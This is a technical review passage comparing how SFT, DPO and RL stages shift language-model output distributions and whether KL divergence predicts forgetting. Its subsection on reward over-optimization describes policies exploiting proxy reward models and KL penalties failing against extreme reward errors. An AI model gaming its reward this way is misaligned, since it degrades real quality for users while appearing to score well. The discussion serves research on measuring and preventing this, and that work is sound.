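To isolate the effect of the training objective, an evaluator would start several runs from the same checkpoint with the same prompts. One run could use SFT on the preferred responses from a set of preference pairs, and another could use DPO on the full pairs. If the prompts have checkable answers, a third run could use RLVR. A fourth could continue the previous stage's training on the same kind of data as before, to show how much any further training would have moved the model.

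The learning rate is harder to match. The objectives produce gradients of different sizes, so the same learning rate may be low for one and too high for another. A fairer approach is to tune it separately for each objective, save checkpoints throughout every run, and plot the shift against both the number of updates and the task score. The evaluator can then compare checkpoints with the same score rather than the final ones.

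Finally, every checkpoint should score the same texts, including responses from each run, so that no objective has the advantage of being measured only on responses from its own run.

*Sparse but Critical* contains a small comparison of this kind between two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs that differed only in their limit on updates. The run with the tighter limit changed fewer positions, but the Qwen team found that its largest JS values were higher. Even with only one setting changed, which run moved the model further depends on whether one counts the changed positions or compares the largest JS values.

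### The noise floor

A measured difference between stages means little unless we know how much two runs of the same stage differ. Repeating a stage with a different random seed changes the order of the training examples and, in RL, the responses the model samples, so the two resulting checkpoints will have different next-token distributions.

The distance between repeated runs can be used to correct the measured shift. Briët and colleagues showed that JS is the square of a straight-line distance in a suitable space. In such a space, each run's movement consists of a part that all runs share and a random part. On average, the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Two independent runs differ only in their random parts, so the squared distance between them contains the random part twice. Averaged over runs,

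$$\text{reproducible shift} = D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{start}, \text{run}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{run 1}, \text{run 2}).$$

Suppose the JS divergence between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoints trained from it is 0.020 nats. If two DPO runs are 0.010 nats apart, the reproducible shift is 0.015 nats, and most of the change would recur in another run. If they are 0.036 nats apart, only 0.002 nats is reproducible. Two runs give only a rough estimate, but using it is much better than assuming the noise is zero.

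Numerical precision sets a second, usually lower, floor. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used to run language models, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a logit in that range by up to 0.0625. If two tokens each have probability 0.50, a change of this size to one logit moves their probabilities to about 0.516 and 0.484. The JS is about 0.0001 nats, far below a threshold of 0.1, but the top token may change. Rank-based measures are therefore more sensitive to rounding than JS is.

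Scoring a checkpoint twice with identical settings can hide this error, since the same rounding may occur both times. Changing the batch size or number format between the two passes is a better test, because it changes the order of the calculations or how they are rounded. Any resulting difference in scores is unrelated to training.

### RLVR and SFT from one base model

*Sparse but Critical* is the best-known comparison of RLVR and SFT. Its main models all started from Qwen2.5-32B, so they are alternatives, not successive stages of one pipeline. RLVR left most positions almost unchanged (over 83% under DAPO and over 98% under SimpleRL), while SFT produced substantially more high-divergence positions and a broader spread of divergence values.

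DAPO has no KL penalty, so the sparse changes can't depend on one. The gap between 83% and 98% is harder to interpret. DAPO's looser update limits could explain why its changes are more widespread, but the two recipes also used different training data. The two runs with different update limits are better evidence that such limits matter.

The contrast with SFT shows that fine-tuning doesn't always leave most positions unchanged. But the size of the contrast depends on the text, because each model was scored on its own responses. Suppose SFT and RL had changed the model in exactly the same way, so that JS is 0.2 nats after prefixes that leave a real choice about how to continue and zero after routine ones. If 5% of the prefixes in the RL model's responses leave such a choice and 20% of those in the SFT model's do, the shares of high-divergence positions will also be 5% and 20%. SFT would appear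 to have changed four times as many positions, even though the two models would give the same predictions at any given prefix.

Such a mismatch is plausible because the SFT model learned to write like DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen team found that the SFT model's high-divergence positions fell where the base model was uncertain more often than DAPO's did. The SFT model was much less uncertain at these positions. So training did change its predictions there, but we don't know how often such positions would occur in text that neither model wrote.

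*The Imitation Game* also found fewer changes after GRPO than after SFT, measured by base rank. It took the problems for both methods from one synthetic dataset, which removes one difference between the methods. But the SFT model was still trained on written solutions and the GRPO model on its own attempts, and each tuned model again generated the text used to compare it with the base.

*The Imitation Game* started from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. All three had already been post-trained, so the ranks describe a further round of training rather than the distance from a pretrained model. A stage that starts from an already post-trained model may have less left to change.

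Both studies leave open whether SFT moves a model further because of its objective or because it usually trains on text from other sources. *ACLArena* provides some evidence, though about weights rather than outputs. Wang and colleagues report that SFT typically changed the weights 3 to 7 times as much as RL did. The largest change came from SFT on quality-filtered responses written by their own RL-trained models. Those models were closely related to the one being trained, so unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Differences in learning rate and number of updates may still explain part of it.

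### One text for every stage

*ACLArena* also compares checkpoints on the same text. The researchers had the checkpoint from the mathematics stage answer three sets of prompts with greedy decoding and stored its token IDs. Every later checkpoint then scored these tokens, and the researchers recorded whether it still ranked the mathematics checkpoint's token first at each position.

They split the positions by the entropy of the mathematics checkpoint's distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. Between 92% and 95% of positions had an entropy below 0.5 nats, so the model was fairly sure of its choice there. At these positions, every later checkpoint kept the same top token at least 99.6% of the time. The table shows agreement at the remaining, more uncertain positions. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

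| Checkpoint after | AIME | GPQA | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, RL (wrote the text) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Search, SFT | 73.8% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Search, RL | 73.8% | 73.7% | 80.3% |
| Customer service, SFT | 67.2% | 69.4% | 75.1% |
| Customer service, RL | 67.2% | 69.4% | 75.2% |
| Instruction following, RL | 66.8% | 68.4% | 72.5% |

Almost all the drop in agreement occurs at the two SFT steps. The later RL steps change agreement by less than one percentage point. Because all checkpoints scored the same text, differences in their writing can't explain this pattern. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the two studies above that SFT, as developers usually do it, changes more predictions than RL.

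The table still doesn't show how far each stage moved the model. Agreement starts at 100% by definition, so the first stage after the reference can only lower it. Later stages can replace one disagreeing token with another without affecting agreement. Agreement would also stay at 73.8% if search RL restored the original top token at 500 positions and changed it at 500 others. Comparing each checkpoint with its predecessor on the same stored tokens would reveal these changes.

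The shift measured for each stage also depends on the prompts. None of the three sets involves searching or customer service, so for the stages that trained those skills, the test measures only side effects on other kinds of text. The last stage, which trained the model to follow instructions, lowered agreement by 2.6 points on IF-Eval but only 0.4 on AIME. Search RL might likewise have changed many more tokens in conversations that use a search tool.

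The researchers did not repeat any of the stages, so this test has no measured noise floor. The differences of less than one point between SFT and the RL that followed might be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same stage. The large drop after search SFT is less likely to be noise, but without a repeated run, we don't know how much of it would recur.

### From SFT to DPO to the final model

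The studies above include no DPO stage. Dalton compared the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and found that the model changed more from SFT to DPO than from DPO to the final checkpoint, which had also gone through RLVR.

He looked at places in written solutions to addition problems where the model adds a carried digit, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". He gave all the checkpoints the same solutions by teacher forcing and measured the relative change in internal activations at an early, a middle and a late layer. He also used the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into a distribution over tokens, and computed the JS between the checkpoints' translated distributions. By both measures, the change was greatest in the late layer, just before the carried digit.

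Both measures are only indirect evidence about the models' outputs, since neither uses their actual next-token distributions. The lens was also fitted to the base model and may not suit the later checkpoints equally well. Just before the carried digit, the DPO checkpoint's own output layer, applied to the translated activations, gave the correct next token a median rank of 33,643, compared with 2 for the base model's output layer. Dalton used the base model's output layer to compare checkpoints, which keeps the translation constant but describes a mixture of two models.

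The sample was also small. It contained 30 passages from 23 problems, and Dalton chose the passages because they strongly influenced the text that followed. In Zhou's study of Tülu 3, the interaction between earlier and later layers also grew more from SFT to DPO than from DPO to the final model. The two results agree, but both concern the inside of the network, so neither shows which stage moved the output probabilities further.

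### Stages in free generation

Free generation can show which stage changed what users receive, though the differences it measures include path dependence. An experiment by Dalton separates the text a checkpoint writes from how it uses that text. The SFT and final checkpoints each wrote working for 100 addition problems, and each then gave a final answer after reading either its own working or the other's.

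| Checkpoint that answers | After the SFT checkpoint's working | After the final checkpoint's working |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89% correct | 96% correct |
| Final | 91% correct | 95% correct |

Both models gave better answers when they used the final checkpoint's working, and which model gave the answer made little difference. The later stages therefore seem to have improved the working more than the ability to use it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of DPO from those of RLVR, and it covers only a narrow task, two-digit and four-digit addition.

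The diversity study by Karouzos and colleagues is the most extensive comparison of stages in free generation. It covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the Olmo 3 base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line and six from RL-Zero, which applies RL directly to the base model. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The researchers converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between the vectors. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

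The table shows how much each stage changed this diversity, in percentage points of the base model's value. The SFT column compares each line's SFT checkpoint with the base model.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Here the contributions do add up, because diversity is a single number per checkpoint and each contribution is the difference between two of these numbers. But they don't capture changes that leave diversity the same. If a stage replaced one set of answers with an equally varied set, its contribution would be zero.

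Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RL and ended with similar diversity, but they lost it at different stages. In the Think line, SFT caused nearly all of the loss and left little for DPO to remove. In the Instruct line, DPO caused more than a third of the loss. RL raised diversity slightly in one line and lowered it in the other. The loss therefore can't be attributed to any one stage without considering the data and the earlier stages.

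Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the difference at SFT comes from the data. The Think examples came from two teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from a broader range of sources. This is reasonable, but the Instruct SFT stage also started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the two stages differed in both data and starting point. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would separate the two effects.

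When the Think models were made to answer without reasoning, their accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the diversity of their answers did not recover. This rules out another explanation, that writing out reasoning makes the final answers more alike.

The choice of measure can change whether post-training appears to increase or reduce diversity. On a creative writing task, diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while diversity of wording, measured by counting distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

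Some of the lost diversity also had no value, because it came from wrong answers, which differ from one another and from the right one. The researchers repeated the comparison using only correct answers. About 83% of the drop remained on IF-Eval, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, so most of the loss on MBPP came from removing mistakes.

The sampling temperature of 0.6, used for all checkpoints, also makes a stage that sharpens the distribution appear to have a larger effect than it would at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature makes probable tokens more probable. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.91 and 0.09, while two equally probable tokens stay equal.

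### Branching factor by stage

The branching factor measures a related property, the effective number of choices for the next token. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that always chooses among four equally probable tokens has a branching factor of 4.

The percentage reduction attributed to a training stage is ambiguous unless its denominator is given. Suppose the branching factor is 12 in the base model, 6 after SFT and 4 after DPO. Relative to the previous checkpoint, SFT cut it by 50% and DPO by 33%. Relative to the base model, the cuts are 50% and 17%. In entropy, the logarithm of the branching factor, SFT accounts for 63% of the total reduction and DPO for 37%.

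Many published figures don't separate the training stages. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) compares the branching factors of base and aligned models from several families. It uses the DPO checkpoint as the aligned version of OLMo 2, so the ratio between the base and aligned branching factors for that model combines the effects of SFT and DPO.

Response length can distort such comparisons, because the branching factor usually falls as a response continues. A stage that makes responses longer will lower the average even if it changes nothing at any position. Yang avoids this problem in a comparison on MMLU by cutting responses to the same length. At every length, Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a lower branching factor than aligned models that answer directly, so their longer responses can't explain the whole difference.

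Even at equal lengths, the branching factor measures how concentrated a model's choices are, not which tokens are likely. If DPO moved all the probability from four equally likely openings to four other equally likely ones, the branching factor would stay at 4 while JS reached its maximum. A small change in branching factor is therefore not evidence that a stage left the model's predictions unchanged.

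## What the size of the shift predicts

Researchers would like to use a divergence to predict outcomes that are slower or harder to measure. They have tested this most often on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities while it learns something new. One study found that KL divergence predicts forgetting closely, but later studies found weaker and less consistent links.

### Forgetting and KL on the new task

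In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they compared SFT with RL that used only success or failure as the reward and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. RL raised accuracy on the new task while leaving scores on other tasks nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the other scores much more, especially after mathematics training.

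They found that KL(start‖tuned) predicted how much ability the model lost, where "start" is the model before this training. The starting language model had already been instruction-tuned, so this KL doesn't measure distance from a pretrained base. The prompts came from the new task, not from the benchmarks that revealed the forgetting, which makes the measure practical because nobody can list every ability a model might lose. KL in this direction is an average over responses from the starting model, but the paper doesn't specify which model generated the responses used for the language-model estimates.

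Shenfeld and colleagues got the closest fit in a much simpler setting. They trained a small neural network to classify pictures of clothes and to name a digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit was correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes. Because each picture had only ten possible labels, they could compute KL without sampling.

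A quadratic curve relating forgetting to KL accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Runs with RL and with two different sets of SFT labels all fell on the same curve. For the language models, R² was 0.71. If forgetting had a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the typical prediction error would be about 2 points with the first fit and 5.4 with the second. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

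They compared KL with other possible predictors, again in the small network:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activation change, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |

They also rejected the number of changed weights as an explanation. RL had seemed to change few weights only because bfloat16 rounded small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same, but the updates were no longer sparse.

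The table is good evidence that output divergence predicts forgetting better than weight change does, at least in this network. The evidence that one direction of KL predicts forgetting better than the other is much weaker, since their R² values differ by only 0.03.

Total variation may do worse because it has an upper limit. Suppose the starting network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2, and SFT always uses 0 as the label for an even digit. The next table shows what happens as training drives the probabilities of the other four towards zero.

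| Probability of each other even digit | KL(start‖tuned) | KL(tuned‖start) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| 0.0001 | 5.76 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

If forgetting continues during this part of training, only the first measure can rise much further with it. JS was not tested as a predictor, but it also has an upper limit and could have the same weakness.

### Does the algorithm matter?

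Settings such as the learning rate can increase both KL and forgetting, so the correlation alone doesn't show that KL explains why RL forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the SFT labels in the digit task. For each picture, they computed the distribution closest to the starting network's that gave only correct answers. This amounts to keeping the network's own probabilities for the correct digits and rescaling them to sum to 1. They then drew labels from this "oracle" distribution and used them for ordinary SFT.

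The oracle-SFT network forgot less than the RL network. In another test on the digits, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between accuracy on new and old tasks. So the distribution the network learned mattered more than the training algorithm. But neither test involved a language model, and nobody can compute the oracle for open-ended text.

On the chemistry questions, the researchers tested whether RL's advantage came from training on the model's own responses or from making wrong responses less likely. RL using only correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a preference method trained on other models' right and wrong responses behaved like SFT. At the same accuracy, the two methods that used the model's own responses had a lower KL than the other two.

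"RL's Razor" also proves that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. The theorem uses KL(tuned‖start) to measure closeness, whereas the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL(start‖tuned). It also assumes that the set of distributions a model can represent has a particular geometry, which neural networks generally lack. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that RL tends to stay close to the starting model, but it doesn't prove the measured relationship between KL and forgetting.

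### A larger KL with less forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, mainly because it trains on the model's own current responses. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference. But KL was a weaker predictor of forgetting than in *RL's Razor*.

The starting models were instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, which were trained further on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. SFT used responses from a 70B model, while "Self-SFT" used the starting model's own correct responses. The drop is the average loss, in percentage points, on tasks other than the training task. The estimates of KL(start‖tuned) use 100 examples from the training task's evaluation set.

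| Model and method | IFEval: drop | KL | MMLU: drop | KL | Countdown: drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 | 47.8 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
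| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

The correlation between KL and the drop across all 18 results is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about a quarter of the variance (R² = 0.27). This isn't directly comparable with the R² of a quadratic curve. GRPO always has a lower KL and a smaller drop than either form of SFT. Without the GRPO results, the correlation falls to 0.37. In four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the model with the larger KL has the smaller drop.

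The KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing overall, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Values as high as 1,254.7 are probably sums over long responses, so part of the difference may come from length. Dividing by the number of tokens might strengthen the correlation across tasks, but it probably wouldn't remove all the reversals between the two forms of SFT.

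### Strong across groups, absent within them

Sheikh studied a related kind of loss, in which a model loses its reasoning accuracy during later, unrelated training. He trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. He then took ten checkpoints and trained each for 20 updates to answer arithmetic problems without reasoning. The accuracy each checkpoint lost had a rank correlation of 0.93 with its KL(base‖tuned) before those updates. The top-p offset doesn't affect this correlation.

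The checkpoints fell into three groups by how much the model had repeated its training texts. The rank correlation was 0.4 within the group with the least repetition and 0.0 within the group with the most. Group membership alone gave a correlation of 0.92, so KL added almost nothing.

A made-up example with twelve checkpoints shows how this can happen:

| Times the model saw each text | KL in nats per token | Accuracy points lost later |
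|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 0.011, 0.012, 0.013, 0.014 | 12, 14, 11, 13 |
| 8 | 0.101, 0.102, 0.103, 0.104 | 52, 54, 51, 53 |

The rank correlation is exactly zero within each row but 0.90 across all twelve checkpoints. Repetition raises both KL and the later loss, so KL indicates which row a checkpoint belongs to but not its rank within that row. Using KL to choose between two checkpoints from the same row would be misleading. Sheikh's groups contain only a few checkpoints each, so his low within-group correlations are also weak evidence that no relationship exists within groups.

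His experiments on mathematics provide a better test because they changed KL without repeating texts. He trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions in several ways, each with 140 updates. A "drilled" model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and a "once-trained" model trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems, but the drilled model's KL was 0.111 nats per token, while the once-trained model's was close to zero. After 20 more updates on ordinary instructions at a high learning rate, the drilled model solved 59.3% of the problems and the once-trained model solved 94.7%.

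A third model was trained on different solutions about once each, but they were sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favors the base model's most likely choices. Its KL was three-quarters of the drilled model's, yet its loss in two harsh later stages was within two points of the once-trained model's. A large KL therefore need not make a skill fragile, although damage might begin at some threshold between the third model's KL and the drilled model's.

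A low KL didn't guarantee safety either. In an exploratory arithmetic run, Sheikh mixed samples from the starting model into the drilling. This kept KL at 0.0085 nats per token, but the model lost 27.1 points in the later stage. The starting model and two checkpoints trained without drilling lost at most 4.2. The added samples came from the same distribution as the text used to measure KL, which partly explains the low value. Zhou found that models with the same outputs can divide the work differently between layers, so output divergence could plausibly miss such a weakness.

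### Later tests of the link with forgetting

Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT produced more forgetting and a larger KL on the training data than GRPO. It then uses KL as a proxy for forgetting, but this comparison of two methods doesn't establish that KL can rank checkpoints from the same method by forgetting.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) examines a method that tries random changes to the weights and combines those that score well. With this method, higher KL was associated with lower scores on an old task. With GRPO, which included a KL penalty, there was no such association, and the old-task score stayed stable over a wider range of KL. A single curve relating KL to the old-task score therefore doesn't fit both methods.

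Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained assistants on synthetic news or biomedical documents with several variants of fine-tuning. For two of the models, they correlated KL per token on the training documents with the drop in performance on IFEval and on a set of hard mathematics problems.

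| Model | Documents | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none is. The table therefore provides no support for using KL to choose among these fine-tuning methods, though it doesn't refute a link between KL and forgetting.

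Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning also had inconsistent effects. In models trained on the news documents, the penalty raised IFEval accuracy from 64.4% to 70.0% for Qwen 2.5 3B but lowered it from 68.1% to 64.9% for Llama.

Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success predicting which abilities would decline. Across seven benchmarks, they correlated how much post-training had improved each score with how much fine-tuning on the news later reduced it. The correlation was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Fine-tuning seems to have moved the models back towards their pretrained behavior.

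After one training run on the news documents, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25.4 points on mathematics, 14.9 on IFEval and only 1.9 on the science questions in GPQA. The resulting checkpoint has a single KL value on the training documents, which can't show how much the losses differ between benchmarks.

### Reward over-optimization

In RL from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. Training can keep raising this score after the responses start getting worse, a problem called reward over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early study relating this problem to the size of the shift. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgments. It then optimized responses for a proxy and tracked the gold score.

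They defined $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{start})}$, using KL between whole responses. In best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and with RL it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. The square root makes sense for small shifts because it grows roughly in proportion to the changes in probability, as does the change in average reward.

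With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25 nats. It is 1.2 at both 4 and 9 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats, so KL predicts the score only if the curve is already known. Gao and colleagues also found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL threshold from one method doesn't carry over to the other. Changing the KL penalty in RL had much the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL.

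*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found a similar rise and fall in quality for DPO and related methods, even though these train no separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before the end of the first pass through the data.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model sometimes makes extremely large errors. For example, if the starting model writes a worthless response once in a million attempts and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points, raising that response's probability to 1% adds about 100 points to the average reward but only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. The reward models they examined didn't appear to have errors of this kind, so the result doesn't explain current failures, but it could apply to future reward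 sources.

### The same number of nats, different consequences

Two shifts of the same size can have very different practical effects. Suppose one training run changes how an assistant greets users, lowering the probability of "Hello" from 0.9 to 0.1 and raising that of "Hi" from 0.1 to 0.9. Another run lowers "safe" and raises "not" (the start of "not safe") by the same amounts after the words "Taking these medicines together is". Both changes have a KL of 1.76 nats and a JS of 0.37. The first makes no practical difference, while the second reverses the medical advice in 80% of the responses that reach those words.

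Unlike the earlier formula for splitting a difference across positions, neither measure accounts for what follows a token. In *Sparse but Critical*, swapping a small share of tokens changed accuracy greatly, so the small share of shifted tokens in the dispute over superficial alignment is not enough to determine how much alignment tuning matters.

Averaging over prompts can hide a serious change. If post-training changes only the medical advice given on one prompt in 10,000, the average KL is only 0.00018 nats. Adding a new greeting on every prompt gives an average KL 10,000 times as high.

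Pinsker's inequality implies that the rate of any behavior, such as refusing or answering correctly, can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL between whole responses in nats. At 0.02 nats, the rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. The bound applies only to rates averaged over the prompts used to compute KL, so a small value on mathematics problems doesn't limit the change in medical advice. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. KL over long responses can easily exceed 2 nats, even when the mean per token is small.

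### Testing a divergence against behavior

To show that a divergence predicts behavior, a study would first have to fix the measure, its direction, the prompts and the source of the responses, then measure the behavior on separate prompts. For forgetting, it could compute KL on both the new task and the old ones to see how much information is lost by relying on the more convenient new-task measurement.

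The checkpoints should include several seeds, learning rates and training lengths for each method, so the study can test the relationship within methods as well as across them. The study should also compare KL with simpler predictors, such as which method was used, the number of updates and the score on the new task.

A harder test is to fit the relationship on some training methods and use it to predict the outcome for another. A study that does this should report the error in accuracy points, because R² depends on how spread out the chosen checkpoints are. It should also vary the divergence while holding the rest of training as constant as possible, as in the oracle-SFT and temperature experiments.

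The behavioral measure also needs checking, because a lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability. After the instruction stage, Sheikh's drilled model scored lower than the once-trained one, but five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on reasoning examples with almost no mathematics worked equally well. Anyone who looked only at the score before this extra training would conclude that the model had lost mathematical ability, although it needed very little training to use that ability again.
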